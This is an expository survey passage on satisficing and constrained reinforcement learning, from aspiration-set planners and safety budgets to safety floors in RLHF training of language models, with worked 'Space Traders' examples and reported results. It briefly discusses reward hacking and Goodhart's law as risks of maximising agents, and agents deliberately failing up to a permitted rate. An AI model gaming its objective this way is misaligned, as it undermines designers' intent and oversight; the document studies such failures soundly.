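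In a test on a small grid, a rover had to reach a goal without hitting rocks. The probability of a crash had to be at most 0.2, and the reward had to be nearly as high as an existing Lagrangian method achieved. The algorithm met both requirements after about 8,000 steps of experience, roughly as many as the Lagrangian method needed. It could also enforce a requirement that the Lagrangian method could not express, that the rover spread its visits across part of the grid.

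### Passing aspirations from state to state

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, developed a planner for known models in which no state can occur twice in a run. They call the acceptable set an aspiration set. The agent carries one with it and revises it after every step:

1. In its current state, the agent chooses probabilities for its actions and an aspiration set for each action. Averaged with those probabilities, the sets must fit inside the current one.
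2. It draws an action.
3. It gives the next state an aspiration set for the rest of the run. Over all possible next states, the rewards on the way plus these sets must average to something inside the action's set.
4. It repeats the process from the new state.

At each step, the agent uses only aspirations that some policy can meet from that point on. Working backwards from the end of the run then shows that the expected total lies in the original aspiration set.

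Thresholded Q-learning failed in Space Traders because it applied the same test at B whichever route the agent had taken to get there. Aspiration sets correct this. The table shows what the agent must achieve from B if the chosen route to B has to meet both original requirements by itself.

| Route out | Success needed from B | Time allowed from B | Possible from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 0.88 | 3 | Yes, by mixing indirect and teleport |
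| Direct | 0.978 | 10.6 | Yes, by indirect |
| Teleport | 1.035 | 17.6 | No |

The agent can still teleport out if another route makes up for it. For example, it can teleport with probability 0.7, aiming for a success probability of 0.85, and otherwise take the indirect route, aiming for 1. The average success probability is then 0.895, and the expected time is 12.6.

In larger problems, the exact set of achievable returns can have too many corners to handle, so the planner uses a simple shape inside it whose corners are the returns of a few reference policies. With two objectives, three reference policies make a triangle. For each action, the planner shifts a copy of the current aspiration set into that action's triangle and shrinks it if it doesn't fit. Dima and colleagues prove that if some policy can meet the original aspiration, there are deterministic reference policies whose triangle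 overlaps it.

Once it has the reference policies, the agent meets the aspiration exactly in expectation, after a fixed amount of computation. Preparing a run takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, and each decision takes time polynomial in the number of objectives. Dima and colleagues have not proven a limit on the time needed to find the reference policies. In their experiments on random problems, the number of attempts grew in proportion to the number of objectives, and they conjecture that this holds more widely.

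### Choosing among acceptable actions

An agent can usually meet an aspiration in more than one way. At each step, the planner picks one candidate action by any rule the designer likes, along with other candidates that can move the average back towards the aspiration. It then gives the first candidate the highest probability consistent with the aspiration.

Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for the free choice. The agent could prefer actions that make the total less variable, or that resemble a default policy learned from people. It could also prefer actions with low disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given point if it malfunctioned or tried to. Disordering potential is the largest entropy any policy could produce from that point, and the planner can compute it by backward induction. In Space Traders, it is 1.36 for the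 indirect route out, 1.55 for the direct route and 1.58 for the teleport, so an agent using this criterion would favour the indirect route.

They advise against fully minimising any of these criteria, since that would make the agent an optimiser again with a different objective. Their agent chooses at random and merely favours actions that score well. They argue that choosing randomly among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because an action chosen this way is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. Quantilizers similarly draw at random from the best few per cent of a reference distribution of actions.

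### Satisficing in bandit problems

Multi-armed bandits are problems with a single state, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. An agent's regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. Without prior knowledge, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of choices made, because the agent can never be certain which option is best. Reverdy and colleagues define a satisficing version that counts only shortfalls below a threshold, so choosing any option above the threshold adds no regret.

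Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, studied a simple rule for rewards of 0 or 1. The agent chooses the option with the highest value of

(number of times tried) × (average reward so far − aspiration level).

If every option looks unsatisfactory, the agent tends to favour those it has tried least. If several look satisfactory, it tends to favour those it has tried most, which protects it from choosing an option that only did well by luck. The agent provably ends up choosing only options above the aspiration level, provided there are any.

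They also show that if the level lies halfway between the best and second-best options, even ordinary regret stays below a fixed limit however long the agent continues. The derivation uses some approximations, but their simulations agree with it. The result depends on knowing where the gap between those two options lies. If the nine deterministic policies of Space Traders are the options and success is the reward, the halfway level is 0.95, and the agent settles on II. With a level of 0.88, it may settle on DI. It then incurs 0.1 of ordinary regret on every trip but no further satisficing regret.

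### The argument against maximising

Maximising one objective tends to push the others down to their floors. In the constrained optimum of Space Traders, the agent loses exactly the permitted 12% of ships, all on the way out, because losing a ship there ends the time count earliest. If the company cares about prompt deliveries, the time objective is flawed, and an agent that minimises time exploits the flaw fully. Dima and colleagues see such behaviour as a major source of risk once AI agents become very capable. They refer to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, and to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

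When an agent selects the option with the highest measured value, that value tends to be too high, even if each measurement is unbiased. Suppose a designer tests 100 policies on 1,000 trips each, and every policy has a true success probability of 0.88. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 0.906 on average. If the designer instead accepts the first policy whose estimate reaches 0.88, that estimate will be about 0.888 on average. Both are too high, but the error from maximising is about three times as large and grows with the number of policies tested.

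A satisficer can also choose a policy that exceeds the floors by some margin. The table compares how five acceptable policies perform when the teleport works 80% of the time instead of 85%, the change that made the constrained optimum fail.

| Policy | Success | Expected time | Success with the worse teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% II, 80% TI | 0.88 | 11.2 | 0.84 |
| 34% II, 66% TI | 0.901 | 13.1 | 0.868 |
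| 48% II, 52% TI | 0.922 | 15.0 | 0.896 |
| 60% II, 40% TT | 0.889 | 13.2 | 0.872 |
| DI | 0.90 | 14.5 | 0.90 |

The constrained optimum, in the first row, misses the success floor by the most, but two other acceptable policies also miss it. So satisficing permits a safety margin but doesn't require one, whereas a raised floor does.

### Which acceptable policy?

The main objection to satisficing is that it doesn't specify which acceptable policy to choose, so the result depends on details of the algorithm. In Space Traders, the search with weighted sums stopped at a mixture of II and TT, but different starting weights could have led elsewhere. The learner that reuses good-enough responses might settle on DI. A linear program could return the constrained optimum, which is also acceptable. Asking only for an acceptable policy therefore doesn't rule out the behaviour that critics of maximising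 warn about. Avoiding that behaviour requires a rule for choosing among acceptable policies, such as the random choice that Dima and colleagues recommend.

Some acceptable policies are wasteful. One succeeds with probability 0.88 in an expected time of 15, while another achieves the same success in 11.2. A company that pays its crews by the hour would prefer the faster one, even though, as Reverdy and colleagues point out, engineers may be indifferent among designs that meet a specification. The company could lower the time limit to 12, but it would need to know that 12 is achievable. Finding the lowest achievable limit means solving the constrained problem. Mannor and Shimkin, like Miryoosefi and colleagues, adapt their methods to do this by tightening the requirement on one objective as far as the others allow.

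Other problems don't show up in the objectives at all. The two floors don't limit how the risk is divided among crews, so the mixture of II and TT meets them just as DI does, although 40% of the mixture's crews fly TT. A designer who notices this can add a floor for the worst-off crew, but no formulation includes floors for harms the designer hasn't considered.

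## Floors on the average and floors on every run

The constrained optimum of Space Traders meets its success floor of 0.88 but still loses 12 ships in every 100. Of the nine deterministic policies, only II loses no ships. The time limit is an even weaker guarantee for a single trip. DI meets the limit of 15 on average time, but every successful trip under DI takes 6 + 10 = 16 units. The average is 14.5 only because one ship in ten is lost after 1 unit.

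| Policy | Success | Average time | Trips over 15 units | Average of the slowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained optimum (20% II, 80% TI) | 0.88 | 11.2 | 20% | 22 |
| DI | 0.90 | 14.5 | 90% | 16 |
| TI | 0.85 | 8.5 | 0% | 10 |
| II | 1.00 | 22 | 100% | 22 |

An average limit suits a cost that the company pays across many trips, such as wages, but not a supply that can run out on a single trip, such as air. If a ship carries air for only 15 units, every DI crew that survives the outward leg runs out on the way home.

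### Stronger kinds of limit

Let C be the total cost of one run and d the limit. The ordinary constraint is E[C] ≤ d. There are four stricter versions, each at least as strict as the one before it if the chance constraint allows the same share of runs that the next one averages:

- A chance constraint limits the probability that a run goes over: P(C > d) ≤ δ. It ignores how far over the run goes.
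- A limit on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) applies to the average of the worst runs, for example the slowest 10%.
- An almost-sure constraint requires the total at the end of the run to be within the limit with probability one: P(C ≤ d) = 1.
- An every-step constraint requires the running total to stay within the limit throughout the run, also with probability one.

The formula for CVaR is

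CVaR(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / (1 − α) }

where 1 − α is the share of runs that counts as the worst, and the best ν is the cost at which that share begins. For the slowest half of trips under the constrained optimum, ν is 10 and the CVaR is 10 + (0.2 × 12) / 0.5 = 14.8. That is within 15, although the slowest tenth average 22.

The almost-sure and every-step versions differ only if the running total can fall. For example, a ship with a 10-unit tank might need 12 units of fuel to reach a port where it can take on 5. Its net use of 7 would be within the limit of 10, but it would run out of fuel before reaching the port.

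McMahan also defines every-step versions of the average and chance constraints. His every-step chance constraint applies to each step separately, so a 1% limit at each of 100 steps could in principle allow a violation in every run. A joint chance constraint instead limits the probability of a violation at any point in the run.

The success floor in Space Traders is already a chance constraint, because the average of a pass-or-fail outcome is the probability of passing. That probability describes how runs vary, whereas high-confidence floors for language models address the designer's uncertainty about whether a floor holds.

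### The price in Space Traders

If every trip must finish within 15 units, no policy succeeds more than 85% of the time, so none can meet the success floor of 0.88. The direct route out leaves only 9 units, and the indirect route home takes 10.

A limit of 17 allows DI. The table gives the lowest expected time for each version of that limit, with the success floor still at 0.88.

| Version of the 17-unit limit | Best mixture | Expected time |
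|---|---|---|
| Average over all trips | 80% TI, 20% II | 11.2 |
| At most 10% of trips over the limit | 60% TI, 30% DI, 10% II | 11.65 |
| Average of the slowest 10% of trips | 43% TI, 55% DI, 2% II | 12.03 |
| Every trip | 40% TI, 60% DI | 12.1 |

Protecting every trip from delay adds only 0.9 units of time on average, because DI is a fairly good substitute for II. Protecting every ship from loss requires II, which takes 10.8 units longer than the constrained optimum.

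### Adding the remaining budget to the state

An ordinary policy chooses its action from the current state, which at planet B is the same however much time the ship has used. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) removes this obstacle by adding the remaining budget to the state. With 17 units for the trip, a ship reaches B with 5 units left after the indirect route, 11 after the direct one and 17 after the teleport. Planet B becomes three states, and the agent can learn to take the indirect route home only in the last two.

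In general, the budget z starts at d, and after each step

z ← (z − cost) / γ

where γ is the discount factor for the cost. As long as z is at least zero, the agent is scored in the usual way. Once z is negative, it pays a penalty n at every step instead. The result is an ordinary problem with one reward, so the Bellman equation holds and any standard learning algorithm applies.

Sootla and colleagues prove that if n is infinite and an optimal policy has a finite cost, that policy stays within the budget with probability one and is the best policy that does. They also prove that the optimal values for finite n converge to the optimal value for infinite n as n grows.

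With a finite penalty n, the agent may still accept a rare violation. If a risky plan gains g on the main objective and goes over budget with probability p, it is worthwhile whenever the expected penalty, roughly n × p, is below g. Deterring a one-in-a-million risk therefore takes a penalty about a million times the gain. In Space Traders a small penalty is enough, because II is always late. When the weight on success is 120, any penalty above 4.5 units per late trip rules II out.

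At a charge of exactly 4.5, TI, DI and II tie, and the mixture that meets the 10% chance constraint is one of many tied policies. So on the enlarged state a chance constraint is an ordinary average constraint and, like others, generally needs a randomised policy and a well-chosen multiplier. CVaR works similarly, with a charge here of 0.75 for each unit of time above ν = 16, but the designer has to find ν as well as the charge.

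The method works without a model of the environment or a safe policy to start from, but it requires a cost that is never negative and doesn't prevent violations during training.

Sootla and colleagues tested it on Car Goal, a simulated task in which a car drives to a goal near an unsafe region. They set the budget at about the average cost of an unconstrained agent. These are the results during training, from 2022:

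| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 | 2.96 |
| Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 | 2.91 |
| Lagrangian with PID control | 13.72 | 48 | 83 | 2.91 |
| Lagrangian with a CVaR limit | 1.02 | 0 | 39 | 2.72 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 2.81 |

The Lagrangian learner slightly reduced both the mean cost and the cost of the bad runs. PID control, which damps the oscillation of the multiplier, lowered the mean further, but its worst 1% of runs were even worse. Under Sauté, at least 99% of runs had zero cost. Since the mean was 0.22, the remaining runs, at most 1%, must have averaged at least 22, so the learned policies still broke the limit occasionally. The loss of task reward was small compared with the variation between runs.

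Both the penalty and the agent's ability to see its budget matter. On a double-pendulum task, an agent trained with the penalty but unable to see its budget left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task. Without the penalty, the agent behaved much like an unconstrained one. Penalties of 10,000 and above produced more outliers than a penalty of 100, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

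The double pendulum also showed that a limit on the average can fail to hold on individual runs even when the environment has no randomness. The Lagrangian agent stayed under the limit from some starting positions and exceeded it from others, but its average still met the limit.

### Penalising only the excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, also put the budget in the state, but their penalty depends on how far a run goes over. The constraint is

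E[max(0, C − b)] ≤ 0

for a budget b. The excess is never negative, so its average can be zero only if no run goes over. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint. In practice they allow a small tolerance, partly because the multiplier could otherwise never come down.

They tested the method on a newer version of the car task, with a budget of 25. Each row covers five training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

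| Agent | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lagrangian | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Excess penalty, trained for one budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Excess penalty, trained for many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

The ordinary agent is the best of the three if the limit applies only to the average, since it has the highest return and a mean cost well below 25. But nearly three in ten of its episodes go over budget, by almost 100% on average. The excess penalty cuts that share to fewer than one in a hundred episodes but lowers the return by 18%. Training for many budgets recovers about half of the lost return and lets the designer change the budget without retraining, but it leads to more violations.

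Moghimi and Ávila Pires acknowledge that they have no theoretical analysis of the method. The 0.7% is therefore a measurement on one task, even though the constraint allows no excess.

### How hard the exact problem is

Adding a budget to the state can make the problem enormous, because it requires a copy of each state for every possible running total. Forty yes-or-no decisions with different costs can produce about a trillion totals.

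A better encoding is unlikely to avoid this in general because, according to McMahan, finding a feasible policy is NP-hard for every constraint type he considers except the average, even if the agent may randomise. He illustrates this with the knapsack problem, in which a person chooses items of different weights and values for a bag with a weight limit. Under an average limit of 10 kg, the agent could pack 20 kg half the time and nothing otherwise. Under an almost-sure limit, every bag must weigh 10 kg or less, so the agent has to solve the original knapsack problem.

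Approximate solutions are much easier to find. McMahan's polynomial-time algorithm for deterministic policies under several average limits also handles chance, almost-sure and every-step constraints, and combinations of them. As before, its policy may exceed each limit by a small ε. For a chance constraint, the slack applies to both the limit and the probability, so the cost exceeds d + ε with probability at most δ + ε. Chance constraints had lacked any such algorithm for over a decade.

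At each step, the algorithm chooses an action and a separate budget for every state that might come next. Under an average constraint, the action's cost plus the probability-weighted average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget. Under an almost-sure constraint, the same limit applies to the cost plus the largest of these budgets. The algorithm rounds budgets to a grid to limit how many it has to check.

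The method needs a complete model, and it can be slow even though it runs in polynomial time. With one constraint, the bound on the running time grows with the sixth power of the number of states, which is a factor of 10¹⁸ for 1,000 states. Halving ε can multiply the running time by up to 8 with one constraint and up to 64 with two. If the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that nearly meets them all is NP-hard.

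### Failing on purpose to save money

A chance constraint permits some rate of failure, and the agent may fail deliberately up to that rate. Suppose a delivery robot can stay at home at no cost and fail, or set out at a cost of 1 and succeed half the time. If the floor on success is 25%, the lowest-cost policy is to set out on half the days and stay at home on the rest.

In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) minimise only the cost of successful runs. They argue that counting the cost of failed runs is the wrong objective when failure is irreversible. For example, how much battery a drone saved doesn't matter if it crashed.

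Setting the cost of every failed run to zero would, on its own, give the agent a reason to crash whenever a run became expensive. The formulation therefore also lets the agent drop an expensive successful run from the count. A dropped run adds nothing to the cost and nothing towards the floor, so the agent has no reason to crash it.

They simulated a robot that had to reach a target with probability 0.6 in four layouts. Cost is the amount of movement.

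| Layout | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, new | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
| Slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

The robots that failed under the standard objective had barely moved, while those that failed under the new one were attempting a short but risky route. Successful robots travelled up to 24% less under the new objective. The average cost over all runs rose in every layout, which is unavoidable when the robot keeps going instead of stopping early.

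A per-step reward can represent the new objective if the state includes the cost so far. The agent receives a bonus λ for a successful finish, and the designer searches for the λ that gives the required probability. Schmid and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the success probability for a known model on a grid, and the bound shrinks as the grid gets finer. The reinforcement learning version needs no grid, but its successful routes had higher costs in three of the four layouts.

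This change wouldn't affect Space Traders because the failed teleports it leaves out of the count already take no time. The best policy is still 20% II and 80% TI.

### A floor that applies again after every step

An average constraint applies only to the expected cost computed at the start of a run. The agent can later reach a situation where its expected future cost is very high, provided that other runs make up for it. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require the expected future cost to be within a limit, which may depend on the current state, after every history that can occur. This is still an average over what happens next, but runs with a different history can no longer make up for a high expected cost.

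The constrained optimum of Space Traders passes this test with a floor of 0.88 at both planets, because its success probability is exactly 0.88 from A and 1 from B. However, it fails if the state includes the route that a crew has drawn, because a crew that draws the teleport has a success probability below the floor. This version of the constraint can therefore express a guarantee to each crew.

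The best policy may have to depend on past states as well as the current one. In an example by Gan and Mandal, a run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3, where the agent can take an action that earns 1 and costs 1. The limit on future cost is 0 in state 1, and it is 1 in states 2 and 3. A policy that depends only on the current state can never take the action, because doing so would break the limit for runs that began in state 1. A policy with memory can take the action only after state 2, which earns the reward in half of all runs.

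No per-step penalty on the original states can make the policy with memory the only optimal one, because the agent would face the same problem from state 3 after either start. The agent has to carry information forward. In Gan and Mandal's algorithm, this information is a target for future reward and cost, which the agent revises after every step, much like an aspiration set.

They prove that finding the best memoryless policy, even approximately, is NP-hard. When policies can use memory, their algorithm finds one in polynomial time that comes within any chosen tolerance of the best reward and the cost limits. Like McMahan's, the algorithm needs a known model, and it also assumes a finite number of states.

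### Demanding zero cost

A limit of zero cost on every run does not require tracking a budget in the state. If costs are never negative, an average of zero means that no run has any cost. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use this in *SB-TRPO* to apply average-cost methods to strict safety.

Existing learners have trouble with a cost limit of zero. A Lagrange multiplier can then only rise, as with a success floor of 1 in Space Traders, so the result depends heavily on its starting value. Other methods cut the cost as fast as possible whenever the policy is unsafe. Wagner and colleagues give a two-state example in which this keeps the agent's reward below that of the best safe policy. The agent sometimes makes a mistake that incurs a cost in one state, so the updates never make it more likely to go there, even though it could learn to avoid the mistake.

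At each update, their method calculates the largest cost reduction that a small change in the policy could achieve, requires only 75% of it, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. They prove that, for finite problems, an idealised version converges to the lowest possible cost and to the best reward among policies with that cost. The method doesn't need a model or a safe starting policy, but it assumes that violations during training do no harm.

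They compared it with ten other methods on seven simulated tasks. The table shows results for five of the methods on the hardest version of Car Goal. Its last column is the average reward when an episode with any violation counts as zero.

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Reward from safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 66% | 1.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 45% | 1.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 75% | 0.23 |
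| CPO | 82% | −0.73 |
| C-TRPO | 89% | −1.9 |

The safest methods had mostly stopped doing the task. SB-TRPO had the best reward of these five, but a third of its episodes contained a violation, even though the limit was zero. On three of the seven tasks, all easier ones, 98% to 100% of its episodes were free of violations. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when deploying such a policy.

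### Acting before it is too late

To stay within a limit at every step, an agent has to act before it reaches the limit. A car heading for a wall 50 metres away at 30 metres per second hasn't hit anything yet, but if it can brake at only 8 metres per second squared, it needs 56 metres to stop.

Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, formalise this for environments without randomness. Let h(s) be positive when state s violates the limit. The value of a state is the worst h that will occur from there on if the agent does its best to keep it low:

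V(s) = min over policies of the largest h along the run

The agent can stay within the limit exactly in those states where V(s) is zero or less. There, it maximises reward using only actions that keep V at or below zero. In all other states a violation is unavoidable, and the agent tries to minimise the worst one.

V depends on the worst value of h in a run, so summing h as an ordinary per-step penalty wouldn't give the same result. A learning agent can still estimate V step by step, by taking the larger of the current h and the value of the next state. But its estimates can be wrong, so Li and colleagues claim the strict guarantee for the formulation and not for the trained policy. In simulations of drones and an F-16 fighter, their method had the best or nearly the best task performance and misclassified few unsafe states as safe.

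### Overriding unsafe actions

A designer can also leave the policy as it is and check each action just before the agent takes it. If the action fails a safety test, a backup controller acts instead.

In Space Traders with a limit of 17 units per trip, an override could make the agent teleport home whenever its chosen route would exceed the limit. An agent following II would reach B with 5 units left and be forced to teleport, which would lower its probability of success from 1 to 0.85. An agent trained with the override in place would choose DI and succeed with probability 0.9. An override meant to prevent the loss of ships instead of late trips would have to replace every risky route with the indirect one, which gives II and takes 22 units.

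Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) compared an override with a Lagrangian learner in *Learning When to Act*. Their agents had to keep a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a small drone stable while adjusting the controls as rarely as possible. The override predicted one step ahead and handed over to a standard controller if the prediction showed a problem, such as the pendulum tilting too far. The Lagrangian agent received an adjustable penalty whenever the same prediction showed a problem.

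The override allowed no violations by construction. The Lagrangian agent's best saved policies had violation rates of up to 35.4%, and by the end of training the rate for the drone was 59%. The override didn't reduce performance either. The Lagrangian agent's intervals between adjustments were 21% to 52% shorter, apparently because it acted cautiously to avoid the penalty. Agents that Haroon and colleagues trained without the override also needed more frequent adjustments.

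The proof covers only a simplified linear model. It shows that a measure of the distance from balance doesn't grow while the backup controller is active, but it doesn't prove that the tilt itself stays within the limit. The method also requires a known point of balance and a backup controller designed in advance, which rules out tasks such as navigation.

On a more complex drone with 12 state variables, the proof no longer applied and the advantage disappeared. Neither agent had any violations, and the Lagrangian agent waited slightly longer between adjustments, 0.31 seconds against 0.30.

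## Safety floors in the training of language models

Developers usually want a language model to be as helpful as possible while its harmful answers stay below some limit. The two aims conflict when a user asks for help with something dangerous, because the model can avoid a harmful answer only by being less helpful.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a model to imitate good answers, which gives the reference model. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y). This training assumes that people prefer y to y′ with probability

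1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)))

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In most of this work the prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the run ends after one step.

### Safe RLHF

A single reward model has to merge helpfulness and harmlessness, much as a weighted sum does. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, instead trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, and put a limit on the average cost:

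maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

The averages cover the training prompts and the model's answers to them. KL measures how far the answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's, β sets the size of the penalty for that change, and d is the cost limit. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the limit by changing the score to r − λc. Dai and colleagues first set a stricter goal, a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt, but replaced it with the average because they saw no straightforward way to guarantee safety for all possible answers.

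Their annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall ranking. The cost model was trained on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels set zero as the boundary between safe and harmful answers, so that harmful answers should have positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

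Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, which had no particular safety training, and ran the whole process three times. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model and added the prompts that exposed its weaknesses. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. By human labels, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The helpfulness rating rose by 364 Elo points, which on the usual scale means that people would prefer the final model's answer to Alpaca-7B's about 89% of the time. New data and new attack prompts contributed to these gains along with the constraint. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to models that handle images as well as text.

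Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but GPT-4, as judge, still rated the results below those of Safe RLHF.

This doesn't show that every fixed weight would have failed. The KL penalty, like a bonus for randomness, breaks the ties that make a fixed weight unreliable in Space Traders. If some policy stays strictly within the limit, there is a fixed weight at which the constrained optimum is the only optimal policy. With the multiplier, the developer doesn't have to search for that weight.

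### Finding the weight for a frozen model

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, do this search without retraining the language model at all. Their method, LARA, relies on a formula for the best policy at a given λ:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β)

In an invented example, the reference model fully answers a dangerous request half the time, with a reward of 4 and a cost of 5, and refuses the other half, with a reward of 0 and a cost of −5. With β = 1, the best policy changes smoothly with λ.

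| λ | Full answers | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73% | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 27% | −2.3 |

A weight of 0.4 meets a limit of zero exactly, but the model still gives a full answer to half of these requests. In use, the frozen model writes several answers and the system picks the one with the highest r − λc, where r is the reward and c is the cost. A higher λ never raises the average cost, so a binary search on a small set of calibration prompts finds the right value.

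On Llama-3.2-3B, the calibrated weight was 0.6. Smaller weights broke the limit on test prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF, which does retrain the model, still achieved the best trade-off of the methods compared.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the estimated weight is close to the right one, given enough prompts and enough sampled answers per prompt. The bound is very loose. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, β = 1 and weights up to 2, reducing one of its error terms to 0.1 takes about 670 billion answers per prompt. The experimental results are much more encouraging. The connection between the weight and the limit holds only for methods that choose among complete answers. For methods that steer the model token by token, Chittepu and colleagues call the weight a heuristic,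 because the exact probability of the next token depends on every possible continuation. They also warn that the calibration may fail if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the chosen answers barely changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues think the model conflates helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models they used as judges. Alternatively, a higher λ may change the learned cost more than it changes actual harm. Human labels could settle which explanation is right.

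### Several floors and a usable final model

Developers release the last model that training produces, so an average over a cycling sequence of models is of little use to them. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) adapts the trial-step idea from work on constrained Markov decision processes and allows any number of floors, each with its own multiplier.

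They prove that the last policy and its multipliers approach the optimum at a geometric rate. The proof assumes bounded scores, a policy that exceeds every floor by some margin, and a reference model that gives every possible answer at least a minimum probability. It also assumes that the algorithm can adjust the probability of each answer directly. For a neural network, they prove only that the model gets within some distance of the optimum. That distance depends on the estimation errors and on the minimum probability, which is tiny for an answer of several hundred tokens, so the guarantee may be weak in practice.

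In Li and colleagues' experiment with Alpaca-7B, the final model met the safety limit and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety than one trained with the standard multiplier method. But they used a single constraint and deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable, so the experiment doesn't test several floors at once or a comparison with a well-tuned version of the standard method.

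### Staying above the floor during training

A method that ends at a safe policy may run unsafe ones on the way, and people have to read the answers of those policies to give feedback. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every policy that the algorithm runs to meet every floor. They replace the multipliers with a barrier:

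maximise V₀(π) + η × Σ log(Vᵢ(π) − θᵢ)

As a policy gets close to a floor, the logarithm falls without limit and pushes the policy back. The algorithm also lets each step use up at most half of the remaining margin. It needs no reward or cost model, because it estimates the margins from people's verdicts on single answers and the best direction from their comparisons.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy stays above the floors, including the slightly altered ones that the algorithm tests to decide which way to change the policy. They assume that training starts from a policy with a known safety margin, that people's judgments follow a known statistical formula, and that whenever objectives are near their floors, some small change to the policy would improve all of them at once.

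They compared it with the multiplier method from *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which treats a conversation as a continuing series of exchanges and also uses no reward model. They used both methods to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had a helpfulness score of 2.39 before training.

| Method | Policies below the floor | Smallest margin | Final helpfulness |
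|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 0% | +0.025 | 2.74 |
| Multiplier | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |

The multiplier method's feasible policies averaged 2.86, so the barrier did reduce helpfulness somewhat. However, the test differed greatly from ordinary training. Only eight of the model's parameters could change, and each run used about 157 million judgments. That is more than any group of people could supply, so Chen and colleagues simulated them with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. A policy that meets its floor on average can also still give an evaluator a harmful answer.

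### Confidence that the limit holds

A developer can measure a model's average cost only on a sample of prompts, and a lucky sample can make an unsafe model look safe. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore set some prompts aside for a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, accepts the trained model only if

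(mean cost) + t × (standard deviation) / √m ≤ d

where m is the number of test prompts and t depends on the permitted error rate δ. For δ = 0.1 and a large sample, t is about 1.28. If the standard deviation were 10, a test with 4,000 prompts would require a mean about 0.2 below the limit. The training stage uses a similarly pessimistic limit so that the model is likely to pass. If it fails, the method returns no model, and the developer can fall back on an earlier one.

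The probability that HC-RLHF returns a model whose true average cost is above the limit is at most δ. This assumes that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large sample, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

The guarantee doesn't mean that 90% of accepted models are within the limit. If training always produced a model barely over the limit, the test would accept about one in ten, and all of the accepted models would be unsafe. In that case, a developer who retrained until a model passed, making up to ten attempts with fresh test prompts each time, would end up with an unsafe model about 65% of the time.

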